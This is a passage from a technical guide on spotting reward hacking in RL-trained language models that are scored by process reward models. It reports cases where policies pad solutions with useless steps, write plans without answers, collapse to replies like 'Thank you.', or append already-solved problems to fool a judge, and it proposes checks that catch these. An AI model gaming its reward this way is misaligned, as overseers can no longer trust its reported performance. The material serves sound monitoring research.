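| ADOPS | 52.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 47.8% |

With the original labels, about 30% of the top-scoring responses are wrong (3.2 out of 10.6). For 86% of the right responses, another response to the same question scores higher. That other response may also be right but have more good lines, so the 86% does not measure how often wrong answers score higher than right ones. Even when both are right, the reward favours longer answers over shorter ones.

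These totals use the dataset's labels, not the output of a trained PRM, so adding up accurate labels is enough to create the incentive. A PRM's errors would be an additional problem.

Although the abstract describes the favoured responses as particularly long and plausible, the paper reports no lengths and trains no policy. It shows that some wrong responses would score highest under this reward, but not how often a policy would learn to write them or how much longer its responses would become. Some of these wrong responses may answer questions for which the dataset contains no correct response, and so would not have been chosen over a correct one. This could explain part of the high figure for Delta, the formula that rewards differences between neighbouring steps.

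GRM removes the incentive by subtracting the mean line reward from each line's reward, so the adjusted rewards always add up to zero and extra good lines can't raise the total. For example, labels of +1, +1, −1 and +1 have a mean of 0.5, so they become 0.5, 0.5, −1.5 and 0.5. The total then differs between responses only because of the success reward, so better and worse attempts at a problem that the policy never solves get the same total.

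### Growth without exploitation

Long responses are often a sign of success, so a monitor that treats length alone as suspicious would stop some successful runs. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer while its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. That model was trained with rule-based rewards and no PRM, and it is much larger than the models in most PRM experiments. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports a similar pattern with longer responses, which came to average more than 20,000 tokens as accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 68% to 80%.

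Response length also increased in nine of the ten smaller models that Zeng and colleagues trained. DeepSeek-Math-7B went from about 300 tokens to over 1,200 within 80 training iterations, and training raised its average accuracy over six benchmarks from 11.3% to 29.2%. In most of their runs, the truncation rate stayed below 5% while the average length of completed responses rose, which is a useful example of healthy length growth.

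The exception was Mistral-7B-v0.1, whose truncation rate was high and whose completed responses varied widely in length. Zeng and colleagues read the responses and found incoherent text in a mixture of languages. They note that the ordinary length curve would not have revealed this. Yet training raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, from 21.2% to 75.0%. High truncation is thus a sign of a problem with the text, but it doesn't show that a PRM caused it, and it can occur in a run whose accuracy improves.

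#### The length bias in GRPO

The training algorithm can also lengthen responses. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, trace this to GRPO averaging the update over the tokens of each response. If two wrong responses both have an advantage of −1, each token gets −0.005 in a 200-token response and −0.0005 in a 2,000-token response. The update discourages the tokens of the short response ten times as strongly, so wrong responses tend to get longer. Right responses tend to get shorter, because the update encourages the tokens of a short response more strongly.

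Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO, a version that does not divide by response length or by the standard deviation of the rewards, on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a reward for right answers only. Under both methods, length at first rose along with reward. Under GRPO it kept rising after the reward had begun to level off, whereas Dr. GRPO limited this growth and produced much shorter wrong answers on the test benchmarks. Someone looking for padding would notice length growing with little gain in reward, but these runs had no PRM to exploit.

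*RL in Name Only?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. Training on both right and wrong responses gave longer outputs than training on right ones alone, and the extra length came disproportionately from wrong answers. The effect may be small early in a run. *R²PO* (2026) compares an untrained model with one after 100 steps of GRPO on 100 school-level problems. Wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens, while right answers stayed at 212. With so few problems, a difference of 14 tokens could easily be noise.

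Switching to PPO does not necessarily remove the bias. The PPO formula does not divide by response length, but Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source implementations they examined in early 2025 did, including veRL, the library that Cheng and colleagues used.

Liu and colleagues say their analysis also applies to process rewards, which suggests a way to distinguish the length bias from padding. The bias lengthens responses with a negative advantage and shortens those with a positive one. Padding that earns process reward should do the opposite, because the padded responses score above the baseline. Plotting response length separately for the two groups would show which is growing. None of these papers reports such plots for a run with a PRM, so the test is a deduction from the formulas.

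#### Repetition early in a run

High repetition early in training can come from the initial model. Xin and colleagues trained policies with three rewards, none of which used a PRM. The longest-repeated-stretch ratio was high at the start because the untrained model often stacked several copies of the command that puts a box around the final answer. This problem disappeared within 15 steps, and the ratio then stayed low. An alarm triggered by the first few steps would have been false, and a baseline taken from them would have been too high to detect a later problem.

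Their average also hides individual failures. In one printed response, a policy trained with a reward for format and length works on a problem about dog walkers that asks for a nonzero value of x. It derives x = 0, says it will solve the problem step by step again, and works through the same equations to the same result more than once. Counting highly repetitive responses, as Cheng and colleagues do, is more likely than an average to reveal such cases.

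#### When the reward pays for length

For comparison, Xin and colleagues also tested a reward known to favor longer responses, which adds the response's length, as a fraction of the limit, to the reward for a right answer. With their limit of 3,072 tokens, lengthening a response from 600 tokens to the maximum adds about 0.8 to the reward, nearly as much as a right answer does. By step 54, 52.9% of the policy's responses reached the limit, and accuracy had suffered.

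Their own length reward is highest at half the length limit and lower beyond it. Under that reward, response length fell for 30 training steps and then grew by 14.0%, while average accuracy improved by 10.5%. The two runs differ more clearly in truncation rate than in the direction of the length curve, since length eventually rose in both. Summing step scores rewards length indirectly, so it is reasonable to expect a surge in truncation there too.

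Truncation can also rise because useful reasoning has outgrown the length limit. Solving the held-out problems again with a higher limit helps to show whether this has happened. The original limit was too low if many of the previously truncated responses now finish with correct answers, but not if they only fill the extra space.

### Shrinking responses

A fall in length is equally ambiguous. In all three main configurations that Xin and colleagues tested, responses got shorter over the first 30 steps as the policy learned the required format and dropped redundant text. With a reward only for correct answers, length mostly continued to fall, yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on three benchmarks rose from 36.6% to 53.0%.

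The training algorithm can also shorten responses. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) examines GSPO, a relative of GRPO that limits each update by the probability of the whole response instead of each token. This limit excludes many more tokens from the update than GRPO's does. Responses with a positive advantage then dominate the update, and dividing by length favours the short ones among them, so responses get shorter and shorter.

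Shorter responses are harmful when the policy drops reasoning it needs. Xin and colleagues tried a version of their length reward that peaks at about 300 tokens, a tenth of the limit. Responses shrank throughout training, while accuracy rose at first and then declined. In an extreme case, Cheng and colleagues saw empty and irrelevant replies under the minimum form of the process reward.

Two cases from outside mathematics show that responses can become much shorter without losing reward. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), a policy rewarded for the correct label shortened its explanations from roughly 250 words to fewer than 50. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a policy that had to pick the better of two research ideas. Near the end of a run of about 24,000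 steps, its responses suddenly became very long and the reward dropped. The responses then shrank to nine tokens, and the reward recovered.

Both papers call this reward hacking, though neither run used a PRM. In the second paper's run, the short answers earned about as much reward as the earlier long ones, so the policy had stopped showing its reasoning without losing accuracy. That outcome is plausible when the task is a choice between two labels. Competition problems usually need written work, so a policy that skips it should also lose accuracy, and held-out accuracy will normally distinguish concise solutions from missing ones.

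### Collapses without a PRM

Sudden changes in length can accompany a collapse in accuracy even when no PRM is involved. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on rewards computed from the policy's own output and logged the policy's entropy. One reward was the share of sampled responses that agreed on the final answer. The other, called self-certainty, was the policy's confidence in the tokens it wrote.

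| Reward | Accuracy on GSM8K | Length and entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between answers | 71.8% at step 120, 0.0% at step 140 | Both rise after the collapse |
| Self-certainty | 22.4% at step 160, 0.0% at step 340 | Length falls from about 990 to 100 tokens; entropy from 2.4 to 0.08 nats by step 60 |
| Both together | 56.6% at step 240, 1.1% at step 260 | Short, template-like responses |

The agreement run ended with long responses whose answers had converged on one value, while the self-certainty run ended with short, predictable templates. Both policies exploited their rewards by raising them without solving problems. Neither reward came from a PRM, so a rise or fall in response length is not specific to process rewards.

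The usefulness of length as an early warning also differed between runs. In the agreement run, length and entropy rose only after the collapse, so they could only confirm it. In the self-certainty run, entropy had fallen almost to zero by step 60, and accuracy was still 22.4% at the evaluation a hundred steps later. A 7-billion-parameter policy left much less time for a warning. It kept roughly its original accuracy through step 80 but scored 0.0% on GSM8K from step 100 onward.

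Joarder and colleagues evaluated accuracy every 20 steps and ran each configuration once, so the exact timing may differ in another run. In a run that mixes a PRM with other rewards, logging each reward separately shows which one rose before accuracy fell.

### Patterns and checks

The checks below use responses the policy has already written, or require one additional evaluation or control run. Several interpretations of these patterns as exploitation are inferences from reward formulas, and some patterns can have more than one cause at once.

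| Length pattern | Innocent reading | Exploit reading | Check that decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong answers both lengthen, with little truncation | Fuller reasoning, or harder problems among those solved | Padding that earns process reward | Held-out accuracy, and length in a control run with the success reward alone |
| Wrong answers lengthen and right ones do not | GRPO's division by response length | Plausible steps on problems the policy cannot solve | A short run without the division, and length split by the sign of the advantage |
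| Truncation rises and repetition stays low | Reasoning has outgrown the limit | New filler, near-synonyms or an appended problem | Accuracy with a higher limit, then a reading of the truncated responses |
| Repetition is high at the start and soon falls | The policy is still learning the answer format | Unlikely so early | Format errors over the first 15 to 30 steps |
| Right answers start to be truncated or repetitive | A change to the prompt or stopping rule | The checker and the PRM both reward looping text | Pause at once, read those responses and grade them again with a stricter checker |
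| Responses shorten but still contain working | Less redundancy, or a length bias in the algorithm | Deletion of steps that score badly | Accuracy on the same problems before and after |
| Responses shrink to a few tokens | The task needs no written working | Empty or irrelevant replies that score well | The share of responses that state an answer, and their accuracy |
| Length and entropy rise as accuracy collapses | An unstable optimiser | Exploitation of the PRM or of another reward | Which component of the reward rose before accuracy fell |

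## Checking what the steps say

Counts of steps, tokens and repeats cannot show whether a new sentence is useful, so someone has to read the responses. A training step can produce 512 responses, which is too many to read, and the first few in the log are a poor sample.

### Which responses to read, and how many

It is worth drawing three sets at each saved checkpoint:

- **The responses with the highest process scores.** Successful exploits collect here. Suppose five of the 512 responses contain a new exploit, and it gives them the five highest scores. The top 20 will include all five, whereas 59 responses drawn at random would miss them more than half the time.
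- **The highest-scoring responses with wrong answers.** These are the cases where the PRM and the answer check disagree most.
- **A random set.** Only this one shows how common a behaviour is.

For the first two sets, it helps to rank responses by how much higher each one scores than the other responses to the same problem. Ranking by raw score fills the top of the list with responses to easy problems, and the relative score is closer to what GRPO learns from.

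The rarer the behaviour the reader wants to catch, the larger the random set must be. If a share $p$ of responses show the behaviour, the chance that $n$ random responses all lack it is $(1-p)^n$. For a behaviour in 5% of responses, this chance first falls below 5% at $n = 59$. The corresponding $n$ is 14 for a behaviour in 20% of responses and 299 for one in 1%. Finding nothing in 59 responses therefore suggests that the rate is below 5%, though it may not be zero.

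The calculation assumes that responses are independent and that the reader never misses the behaviour. Responses to the same problem tend to share habits, so each of the 59 should come from a different problem. A reader who recognises the behaviour four times out of five needs 74 responses. Mixing in unlabelled responses from a control run is also sensible, because healthy policies also produce some strange responses, and a reader who expects exploitation tends to find it.

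### Plans that the policy never carries out

The "only thinking, not solving" responses from Cheng and colleagues are easy to mistake for good work. One responds to a problem that asks for the value of 1/cos² 10° + 1/sin² 20° + 1/sin² 40°.

The response has seven steps with tidy headings. It proposes rewriting the terms as squares of tangents and cotangents, collecting the constants and trying an identity for tan 3x. The last step is to add everything up "to arrive at the final numerical value of the expression", but the response ends without a number.

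The plan is sound. Each term equals 1 plus the square of a tangent, and the three squares add up to 9, so the answer is 12. No step is false, so a PRM that scores them all highly has not made an obvious mistake, and a reader who looks only for errors would also pass the response. Asking what each step establishes beyond the problem and the earlier steps works better, because it shows that most of these steps only name something to try.

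### Replies that avoid the problem

When Cheng and colleagues trained on the PRM alone, runs most often ended with cruder replies, such as "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or an empty response. They attribute this to causal attention, which lets a language model use only the current token and earlier ones when it processes each token. The PRM's score for "Thank you." therefore cannot depend on whether a solution follows.

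Causal attention seems to be only part of the explanation. It prevents a PRM from taking into account that the response is about to end, but "Happy Birthday." is irrelevant to a mathematics problem whatever comes next, so the PRM could still score it low.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) offers evidence that the labels matter too. With a supervised PRM as the only reward, a 7-billion-parameter policy ended up writing empty or nonsensical responses. With a PRM trained without step labels, exploitation began much later, and the policy eventually wrote one reasoning step and stopped. The researchers then trained another PRM on the PRM800K solutions, replacing the human labels with the unsupervised PRM's. With this PRM, the policy no longer gave trivial replies, but it still exploited the reward by packing a full solution into one long step. If this PRM also used causal attention,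 as seems likely, trivial replies are less inevitable than Cheng and colleagues suggest.

Generative PRMs may not solve the problem either, because a model that reads the whole response can fail in the same way. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which a 72-billion-parameter language model compared each complete response with a reference answer. The policy still collapsed to responses of fewer than 30 tokens, made up of openers such as "Thought process:".

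The kind of bad text that earns reward also depends on what the PRM estimates. In the runs by Tiwari and colleagues, the policy trained on the Qwen PRM collapsed to one sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That PRM checks for the first error, and the sentence contains none. The Skywork PRM estimates the chance of eventual success, which an opening sentence doesn't improve, so text has to look like progress to earn reward. The policy trained on it wrote elaborate but flawed solutions.

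Tiwari and colleagues call the two styles "vacuous safety" and "performative complexity". A reader should probably look for missing work under a PRM that locates errors and for confident false claims under one that estimates success. The evidence comes from only two PRMs, which also differed in size and in how step scores became a reward (the minimum score for Qwen, the last step's score for Skywork), so what each PRM estimates may not be the only cause of the difference in style.

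### A solved problem after the answer

Rahman and colleagues print a response to a problem about Aya, who walks 9 kilometres and stops at a coffee shop. The problem gives her total time at two speeds, and the task is to find the total time in minutes at a third. The policy correctly calculates her first speed as 2.5 kilometres per hour. Two more short calculations would give a 24-minute stop and a total of 204 minutes, but the policy gives 2.5 as its answer. It then generates an unrelated exercise, multiplying a small matrix by −1/2, solves it correctly, and repeats the exercise. The reward model scored the response 1.0.

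The reward here was based only on the reward model's final verdict, with no format rules. The reward model reads the entire response before judging whether the answer is correct, and the last answer it reads is correct for a different problem from the one posed.

Rahman and colleagues saw this failure with three reward models. Two were generative PRMs, one of which also explained its marks. With both, the reward reached its maximum within 100 steps as accuracy collapsed. The third was an outcome reward model, which judged only the final answer. Training with it went smoothly until step 400 and then suddenly collapsed, so anyone who had stopped reading responses after 300 clean steps would have missed the failure.

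A policy can learn the same trick without a PRM. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), the reward was a language model's confidence in the text. When a fixed copy of the untrained model supplied the reward, the policy began appending an already solved problem to its responses at around update 100. Response length jumped and accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the current policy supplied the reward. But when Rahman and colleagues tried that version, accuracy collapsed after 150 steps as the policy learned to write confidently wrong answers.

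### Counting what a reader has found

Once a reader has found a behaviour, a script can often count it in every response. Plotting the counts over training gives a curve to compare with the process score.

| Content | Example | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Plan without calculation | Seven steps on the trigonometric sum, no value | Responses that end before the length limit without a final answer |
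| Empty or irrelevant reply | "Happy Birthday." | Very short responses, and identical responses to different problems |
| Appended problem | Aya's walk, then a matrix exercise | Responses with text after the answer, or with more than one boxed answer |

The counts take little enough compute to run at every training step, so people need to read responses mainly to find behaviours that nobody has thought to count. A count is much less useful once it becomes part of the reward. Rahman and colleagues gave a response zero reward unless it had exactly one answer tag and one boxed answer, with no text after the answer. Under those rules the third count should stay near zero, but a policy could still work through an easy extra problem before its answer.

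### Rewording the solutions

Reading a policy's solutions can show that it has adopted a peculiar style, but not how much reward the style earns. Tiwari and colleagues measured this for the policy they had trained on the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM. They reworded its solutions to AIME 2025 problems, which it had not trained on, without changing the mathematics. For example, "Compute the sum of the first three terms" might become "Add the initial three numbers together". They then scored the new versions with the PRM.

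| Solutions | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |
| Trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the reward by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that gain, or 43%. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the removed part to style and the rest to content.

The drop after training is surprisingly large, about eight times the average drop from rewording ordinary solutions. Rewording lowered the reward from a Skywork PRM by only 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

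Training itself could explain the difference. GRPO reinforces whatever wording happens to score well, so after enough updates almost any paraphrase will score lower than the original. The wording of ordinary solutions was not optimized against this PRM, so a paraphrase is as likely to score well as the original.

However, the two tests used different PRMs. The test on ordinary solutions used the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model, and Tiwari and colleagues report no such test for the smaller one, which may well be more sensitive to wording in general. They also searched for 100 tokens that would raise the reward when added to the end of a flawed solution. On new problems, these tokens raised the smaller model's mean reward from 0.305 to 0.924, but the larger model's only from 0.320 to 0.377.

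Rewording the untrained policy's solutions and scoring them with the same small PRM would separate the two explanations, so any repeat of the test should include this control. If their scores fell by 0.02, the style share would be (0.169 − 0.02)/0.395, or 38%; a fall of 0.10 would make it 17%. This correction is rough because scores that start at 0.246 have less room to fall.

The remaining 57% of the gain may not reflect better mathematics either. After rewording, a PRM that estimates the chance of success still gave these solutions 0.472 on average, although the policy never solved more than 4% of its training problems. Much of the score that remained must also have been too high, perhaps because paraphrasing preserves confident false claims. The 43% therefore estimates how much of the gain came from wording, and the share due to exploitation could be much larger.

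The test would miss some exploits. A paraphrase of "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step" contains no errors, just like the original, so the Qwen PRM would presumably still score it highly. The test would then find no effect of style, even in a run whose entire gain came from exploitation.

### Deleting steps

Detecting padding requires a different test, which is to remove a step and check whether the answer still follows. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) formalizes this idea by defining a step's necessity as the probability that a correct answer would have been wrong if a different step had taken its place.

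Researchers have tried versions of this on reasoning models, but apparently not on policies trained with a PRM. The results suggest it would raise many false alarms. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), removing or altering a single step made no meaningful difference in the vast majority of cases. The paper's explanation is that reasoning is redundant, so the model can recover the answer from the other steps.

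*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) describes a stricter version, which replaces a step with a corrupted one and has the model regenerate the rest of the solution several times. A step gets a high score if the new attempts usually fail. Across ten questions, the average score was 0.41, and it rose to 0.88 after the researchers pruned the less important steps. The original solutions evidently contained many steps the model could do without.

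A step may be removable only because another step repeats it. Of the two solutions from Rahman and colleagues to the problem about number bases, even the 19-step one, from before most of the inflation, states the same congruence in its fifth and sixth steps. Removing either step changes nothing, but removing both might, so a removable step is weak evidence of padding. A rise in the share of removable steps is better evidence, provided that the comparison uses the same problems and a control run without the PRM shows no such rise. Removing several steps at once, such as all the restatements of the question, also makes it less likely that a remaining copy will make up for a removed one.

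The result also depends on which model completes the shortened solutions. A strong model may solve the problem without any of the steps, which makes every step look unnecessary. The untrained policy is a reasonable choice, as long as someone also measures how often it succeeds without being given any steps. With 59 solutions of 20 steps and eight completions for each deletion, the test needs 9,440 completions, about as many responses as 18 training steps produce at 512 each. That is practical at a few checkpoints but not throughout a run.

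### Checks and second thoughts

Checking and backtracking are the hardest content to judge because, as Cheng and colleagues accept, they can also improve a policy's reasoning. Deleting a step doesn't always settle whether it is useful. In the 39-step solution from Rahman and colleagues, the policy wrongly lists 14 as a candidate, which gives a base of 7, and later rejects that base. Without the rejection, the final sum would be 77 instead of 70, so the step counts as necessary. But the shorter solution doesn't contain the mistake, so it doesn't need the check.

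The value of checks is easier to judge from solutions that already contain an error when the check begins. How often all checks find something is a poor measure, since a policy that makes few mistakes will have few to find. Suppose a reader examines 200 checks, and 40 of them follow an error. The checks are useful if the policy corrects 20 of those 40 errors, but they add little if it corrects only two, however careful they sound.

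Planting 40 such errors is quicker than finding them by hand. An evaluator can take correct solutions that contain a check, change a number in the calculation before the check, cut the text off where the check begins, and let the policy continue. Running the same altered solutions through the untrained policy shows whether training has improved the checking. If the trained policy writes twice as many checks but catches no more of the planted errors, the extra checks are padding.

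## Confirming a suspected exploit by changing the reward

Reading the responses can show that a policy pads its solutions, but not that the process reward is the cause. The training algorithm, the prompt or the answer checker could also be responsible. Changing the reward can separate these causes. If the policy pads because padding increases the reward, removing that increase should stop the padding from spreading, and accuracy should hold steady or improve. If the extra text was helping the policy reason, accuracy should fall when the text disappears.

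Removing the reward for a behaviour stops training from reinforcing it, but the behaviour may level off instead of vanishing unless the new reward also penalises it. The policy must also still write some ordinary solutions. If every response is "Thank you.", all the responses to a problem earn the same reward, and the update has no better response to reinforce. The test therefore works best while only a minority of responses show the suspected behaviour.

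### The order of work

1. Save the policy, the optimiser's state, the position in the problem list and, with PPO, the value model. Keep the latest responses too.
2. Score those responses, and an equal number from an early checkpoint, with a second PRM and with an answer checker that took no part in training.
3. Start two runs (branches) from the saved checkpoint. Change one thing about the reward in one branch and nothing in the other.
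4. Train both for the same number of steps on the same problems, and log the original process score in both. Then compare the suspected behaviour and the held-out accuracy.

Re-scoring comes first because it needs no training and can settle the question early. If the trusted checker rejects answers that the training checker accepted, the training checker needs repair regardless of how the PRM behaves.

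Two PRMs rarely use the same scale, so it helps to divide the rise in each one's mean score by the standard deviation of its own early scores. Suppose the training PRM's mean rises from 0.50 to 0.90 and its early scores had a standard deviation of 0.20, which makes the rise two standard deviations. If the second PRM's mean rises from 0.55 to 0.58 and its early scores had a standard deviation of 0.15, its rise is only 0.2 standard deviations, so most of the improvement appears only in the training PRM's scores.

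The second PRM should differ from the training PRM in its base model and its labels. In *SPARK* (another title for the *ScalePRM* study), Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained three reward models that were all exploited through appended problems. All three were built from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained on verdicts from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, so using one to check another would probably have missed the exploit.

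A high benchmark score is no substitute for this difference, since policies exploited three PRMs that scored well on ProcessBench. The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on correct and incorrect solutions. The two PRMs from Rahman and colleagues that mark individual steps scored 67.5 and 65.7, compared with 61.9 for GPT-4o. The PRM that Cheng and colleagues trained scored 57.5, just above the previous best of 56.5 for an open PRM.

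The branches can then end in several ways:

| Branch with changed reward | Unchanged branch | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour stops spreading; accuracy holds or rises | Behaviour keeps spreading | The reward was paying for a useless behaviour |
| Behaviour declines; accuracy falls | Behaviour keeps spreading; accuracy holds | The behaviour was helping |
| Behaviour keeps spreading | Behaviour keeps spreading | The cause lies elsewhere, or the new reward still pays for it |
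| Behaviour stops spreading | Behaviour stops spreading | The growth would have ended anyway |

The most informative change is to stop rewarding one behaviour while leaving the reward for ordinary solutions unchanged. Setting the weight of the process reward to zero is simpler and shows whether the PRM is involved at all, but not which of several behaviours it was rewarding.

Branching takes much less compute than repeating a run. Gao and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter policies for about 20 hours on 64 GPUs, or 1,280 GPU-hours. Two branches, each a tenth as long, would take about 256 GPU-hours in total.

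None of these three studies reports re-scoring a run with a second PRM or branching from a checkpoint that had started to exploit its reward. Their evidence comes from separate runs with different rewards, an approach that follows the same logic but takes more compute.

### Clip and Delta on MATH

Gao and colleagues' comparison resembles a branching test that starts at training step zero. It keeps the policy, the PRM and the training problems the same and changes only how the step scores are treated. Clip caps the reward for each reasoning step at zero, and Delta rewards differences between neighbouring reasoning steps. All the runs in the table also used the success reward and lasted five epochs.

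| Process reward added | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy | Greedy difference in problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.58% | 27.05% | – |
| Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% | −14 |
| Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% | +5 |
| Clip, then Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% | +43 |

With the plain sum, greedy accuracy dropped to 11.16% after one epoch. With every repaired version, it is at least 19 points higher after five times as much training. The paper does not state the size of the test set, but its greedy scores on MATH are multiples of 0.02%, which fits the standard 5,000 problems. With that many problems, the standard error of the difference is about 0.8 points, so chance in the choice of test problems cannot explain the recovery.

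The evidence that the repaired PRM beats the success reward alone is much weaker. The best gain is 0.86 points, with a standard error of 0.9 points if the errors are independent. Both policies answered the same problems, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise. If 500 of the 5,000 problems had different results under the two policies, the standard error would be 0.45 points, and the gain would still fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Small changes in the set-up matter about as much. When Gao and colleagues trained on the success reward alone but used 2,048 problems with four solutions each per batch, instead of 1,024 with eight, greedy accuracy was 30.66%, one problem short of Delta's score.

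Repeating the comparison across models gives stronger evidence. Gao and colleagues trained six policies with the success reward alone and with a process reward, adjusted by Clip and Delta, added to it. Adding the process reward raised greedy accuracy on MATH for five of the six, with an average gain of 0.36 points over all six. It raised sampled accuracy for all six, by an average of 1.24 points. If the process reward made no difference and the runs were independent, at least five of six greedy scores would rise about one time in nine, and all six sampled scores one time in 64. The process reward probably gives a small real gain when the policy samples its answers.

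The share of problems that the policies solved at least once in 16 attempts changed little, by between −0.18 and +0.44 points. The process reward therefore seems mainly to have helped the policies solve problems more often that they could already solve sometimes.

Gao and colleagues plot the growth in step count under the plain sum but give no step counts for Clip or Delta, so this ablation leaves out half of the test. The accuracy results strongly suggest that the padding went away, but they don't measure it.

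### Adding a few known answers

Cheng and colleagues kept the PRM and the minimum form and added a success reward on about 800 randomly chosen problems of the 8,000 in their training set. The best checkpoint of their 7-billion-parameter mathematical policy averaged 53.3% over five benchmarks, but its lead over the policy trained with the PRM alone comes almost entirely from nine problems in AMC23.

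Giving every problem equal weight removes most of that lead. The policy with some known answers solved about 850 of the roughly 1,500 problems in the five benchmarks, and the policy without them solved about 843.

The jump on AMC23 did not recur in the other two policies. Qwen2.5-7B scored 60.0% on it with either reward, and the 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained two problems. Over all the benchmarks, these policies solved about 36 and 27 more problems when trained with the known answers, gains of 2.4 and 1.8 points with a standard error of about 1.8. The direction is encouraging, but one row of the Qwen2.5-7B results may be a copying error, because the paper prints the same five scores for the PRM alone and, elsewhere, for a run of 230 steps with some known answers.

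Best-checkpoint scores also don't show the most important difference between the rewards, which is how stable training was. With the PRM alone, the best checkpoint presumably came before the exploit at step 270, so a team that let the run finish would have ended up with a much worse policy. With known answers for some problems, training was about as stable as with known answers for all of them.

The run with the PRM alone also used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, half that of the other run, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward. A lower rate would normally delay a collapse, so this difference probably biases the comparison against the mixed reward. The stability of the curves is therefore stronger evidence than the 53.3%.

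The protection may still be weak. The success reward is 1 and applies to a tenth of the problems, so a policy that solves 70% of them would lose an average of only 0.07 per response by replying "Thank you." to everything. If such replies raised the process score by more than 0.07 on average, they would still increase the total reward. This could help explain why the same known answers failed to prevent the early collapse under the summed reward, where exploits can gain much more. It also suggests that the proportion of known answers matters less than the size of their reward relative to the reward gained from the exploit.

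### Format rules and step penalties

The format rules that Rahman and colleagues introduced are the most precise reward change in these studies. A response that continues after its answer earns no reward. An ordinary solution that follows the rules earns the same reward as before, so the rules mainly affect responses with an appended problem.

The researchers used step penalties to correct rewards that encouraged too many or too few steps. The table lists the results, including what the paper leaves out.

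| Reward and change | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|
| Final verdict, format rules added | Training reward reaches 1.0 within 50 to 100 steps; accuracy on MATH-500 falls to near zero | 85.4% on MATH-500 with the PRM that explains its marks, and 82.8% with the one that doesn't |
| Selective Advantage, step penalty added | Step count rises throughout training | 44.0% average accuracy; no step count given |
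| Global Step-Reward, step penalty added | Step count falls to one | 41.19% average accuracy; no step count given |

The policy scored 79.0% on MATH-500 before reinforcement learning. Training with the format rules raised this score, while training without them wiped out almost all of the policy's accuracy. The collapsed runs were scored by averaging over eight attempts and the repaired runs by a single greedy attempt, but this difference cannot explain a gap of that size.

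The final scores may slightly overstate the performance of the repaired runs. The 85.4% policy's scores on MATH-500 and the two AIME exams average 45.1%, but the paper's discussion of the training curves gives the same average as 41.13%. For the PRM that gives marks without explanations, the two figures are 42.1% and 34.0%. Rahman and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. The final scores may come from a more favourable checkpoint.

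The accuracies in the table are presumably for runs that included step penalties. Without step counts from those runs, or accuracies from the runs without penalties, it is impossible to tell how well the penalties worked or whether they reduced accuracy.

A more useful comparison starts from the formula that took a policy from 19 steps to 39 on one problem. That formula combines the fraction of correct steps with the final verdict. Dropping the fraction and keeping the verdict removes the reward for splitting steps. In the runs by Rahman and colleagues, the training reward then no longer shows the same steady climb, and average accuracy is higher. This fits the exploit explanation, which predicts that removing the reward for splitting will not lower accuracy.

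### Ways a branch can mislead

A new formula usually changes the size of the rewards as well as the behaviour they encourage. Suppose total process rewards have a standard deviation of 3 under the old formula and 0.3 under the new one. Adam, the optimiser that Gao and colleagues use, largely cancels a change in the overall scale of the updates, but not a change in the balance between rewards. In this example, the success reward and the KL penalty would count for ten times as much relative to the process rewards, and the padding might stop for that reason alone.

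A third branch can test this by keeping the old formula and cutting its weight to a tenth. If padding stops there too, the balance of rewards was at least part of the problem. The normalised PRM that Gao and colleagues tried is a rough version of this control, since it rescales the step scores but still rewards easy steps. Accuracy held for two epochs and then collapsed, which suggests that rescaling delays the collapse without removing its cause.

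Differences in learning speed also complicate the comparison, because a branch that learns half as fast will pick up an exploit more slowly. Comparing the branches at the same KL distance from the shared checkpoint, as well as at the same training step, makes it easier to see whether learning speed explains a difference between them.

A short branch can miss an exploit that takes longer to appear. With the minimum formula that Cheng and colleagues used, a 200-step branch would have missed the empty replies, which took over only at around step 270. A new exploit can also replace the old one, as happened when they withheld reward from repetitive answers. A changed reward therefore needs the same monitoring as the original, including reading its highest-scoring responses, because a count designed for the old exploit will probably not catch a new one.

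One pair of runs is also weak evidence about accuracy. Tan and colleagues ran one configuration three times, and its MATH-500 scores had a standard deviation of 1.0 point. If branches vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so a two-point gap could easily be due to chance. Averaging three runs of each branch would reduce that standard deviation to 0.8 points. Branches from one checkpoint may vary less than full runs because they share most of their training history. A team can check this by running the unchanged branch twice with different seeds.

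Settings that seem minor can have effects of the same size. With Qwen2.5-7B, Cheng and colleagues varied only the temperature in the minimum formula, and the average over five benchmarks was 42.8% at 0.01, 45.6% at 0.1 and 42.8% at 1.0. Step counts and truncation rates often change by much more than their noise, so a single pair of branches is usually enough to tell whether the behaviour stopped. Telling whether accuracy improved by a point or two takes repeated runs and a large test set.

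### Rolling back, continuing or stopping

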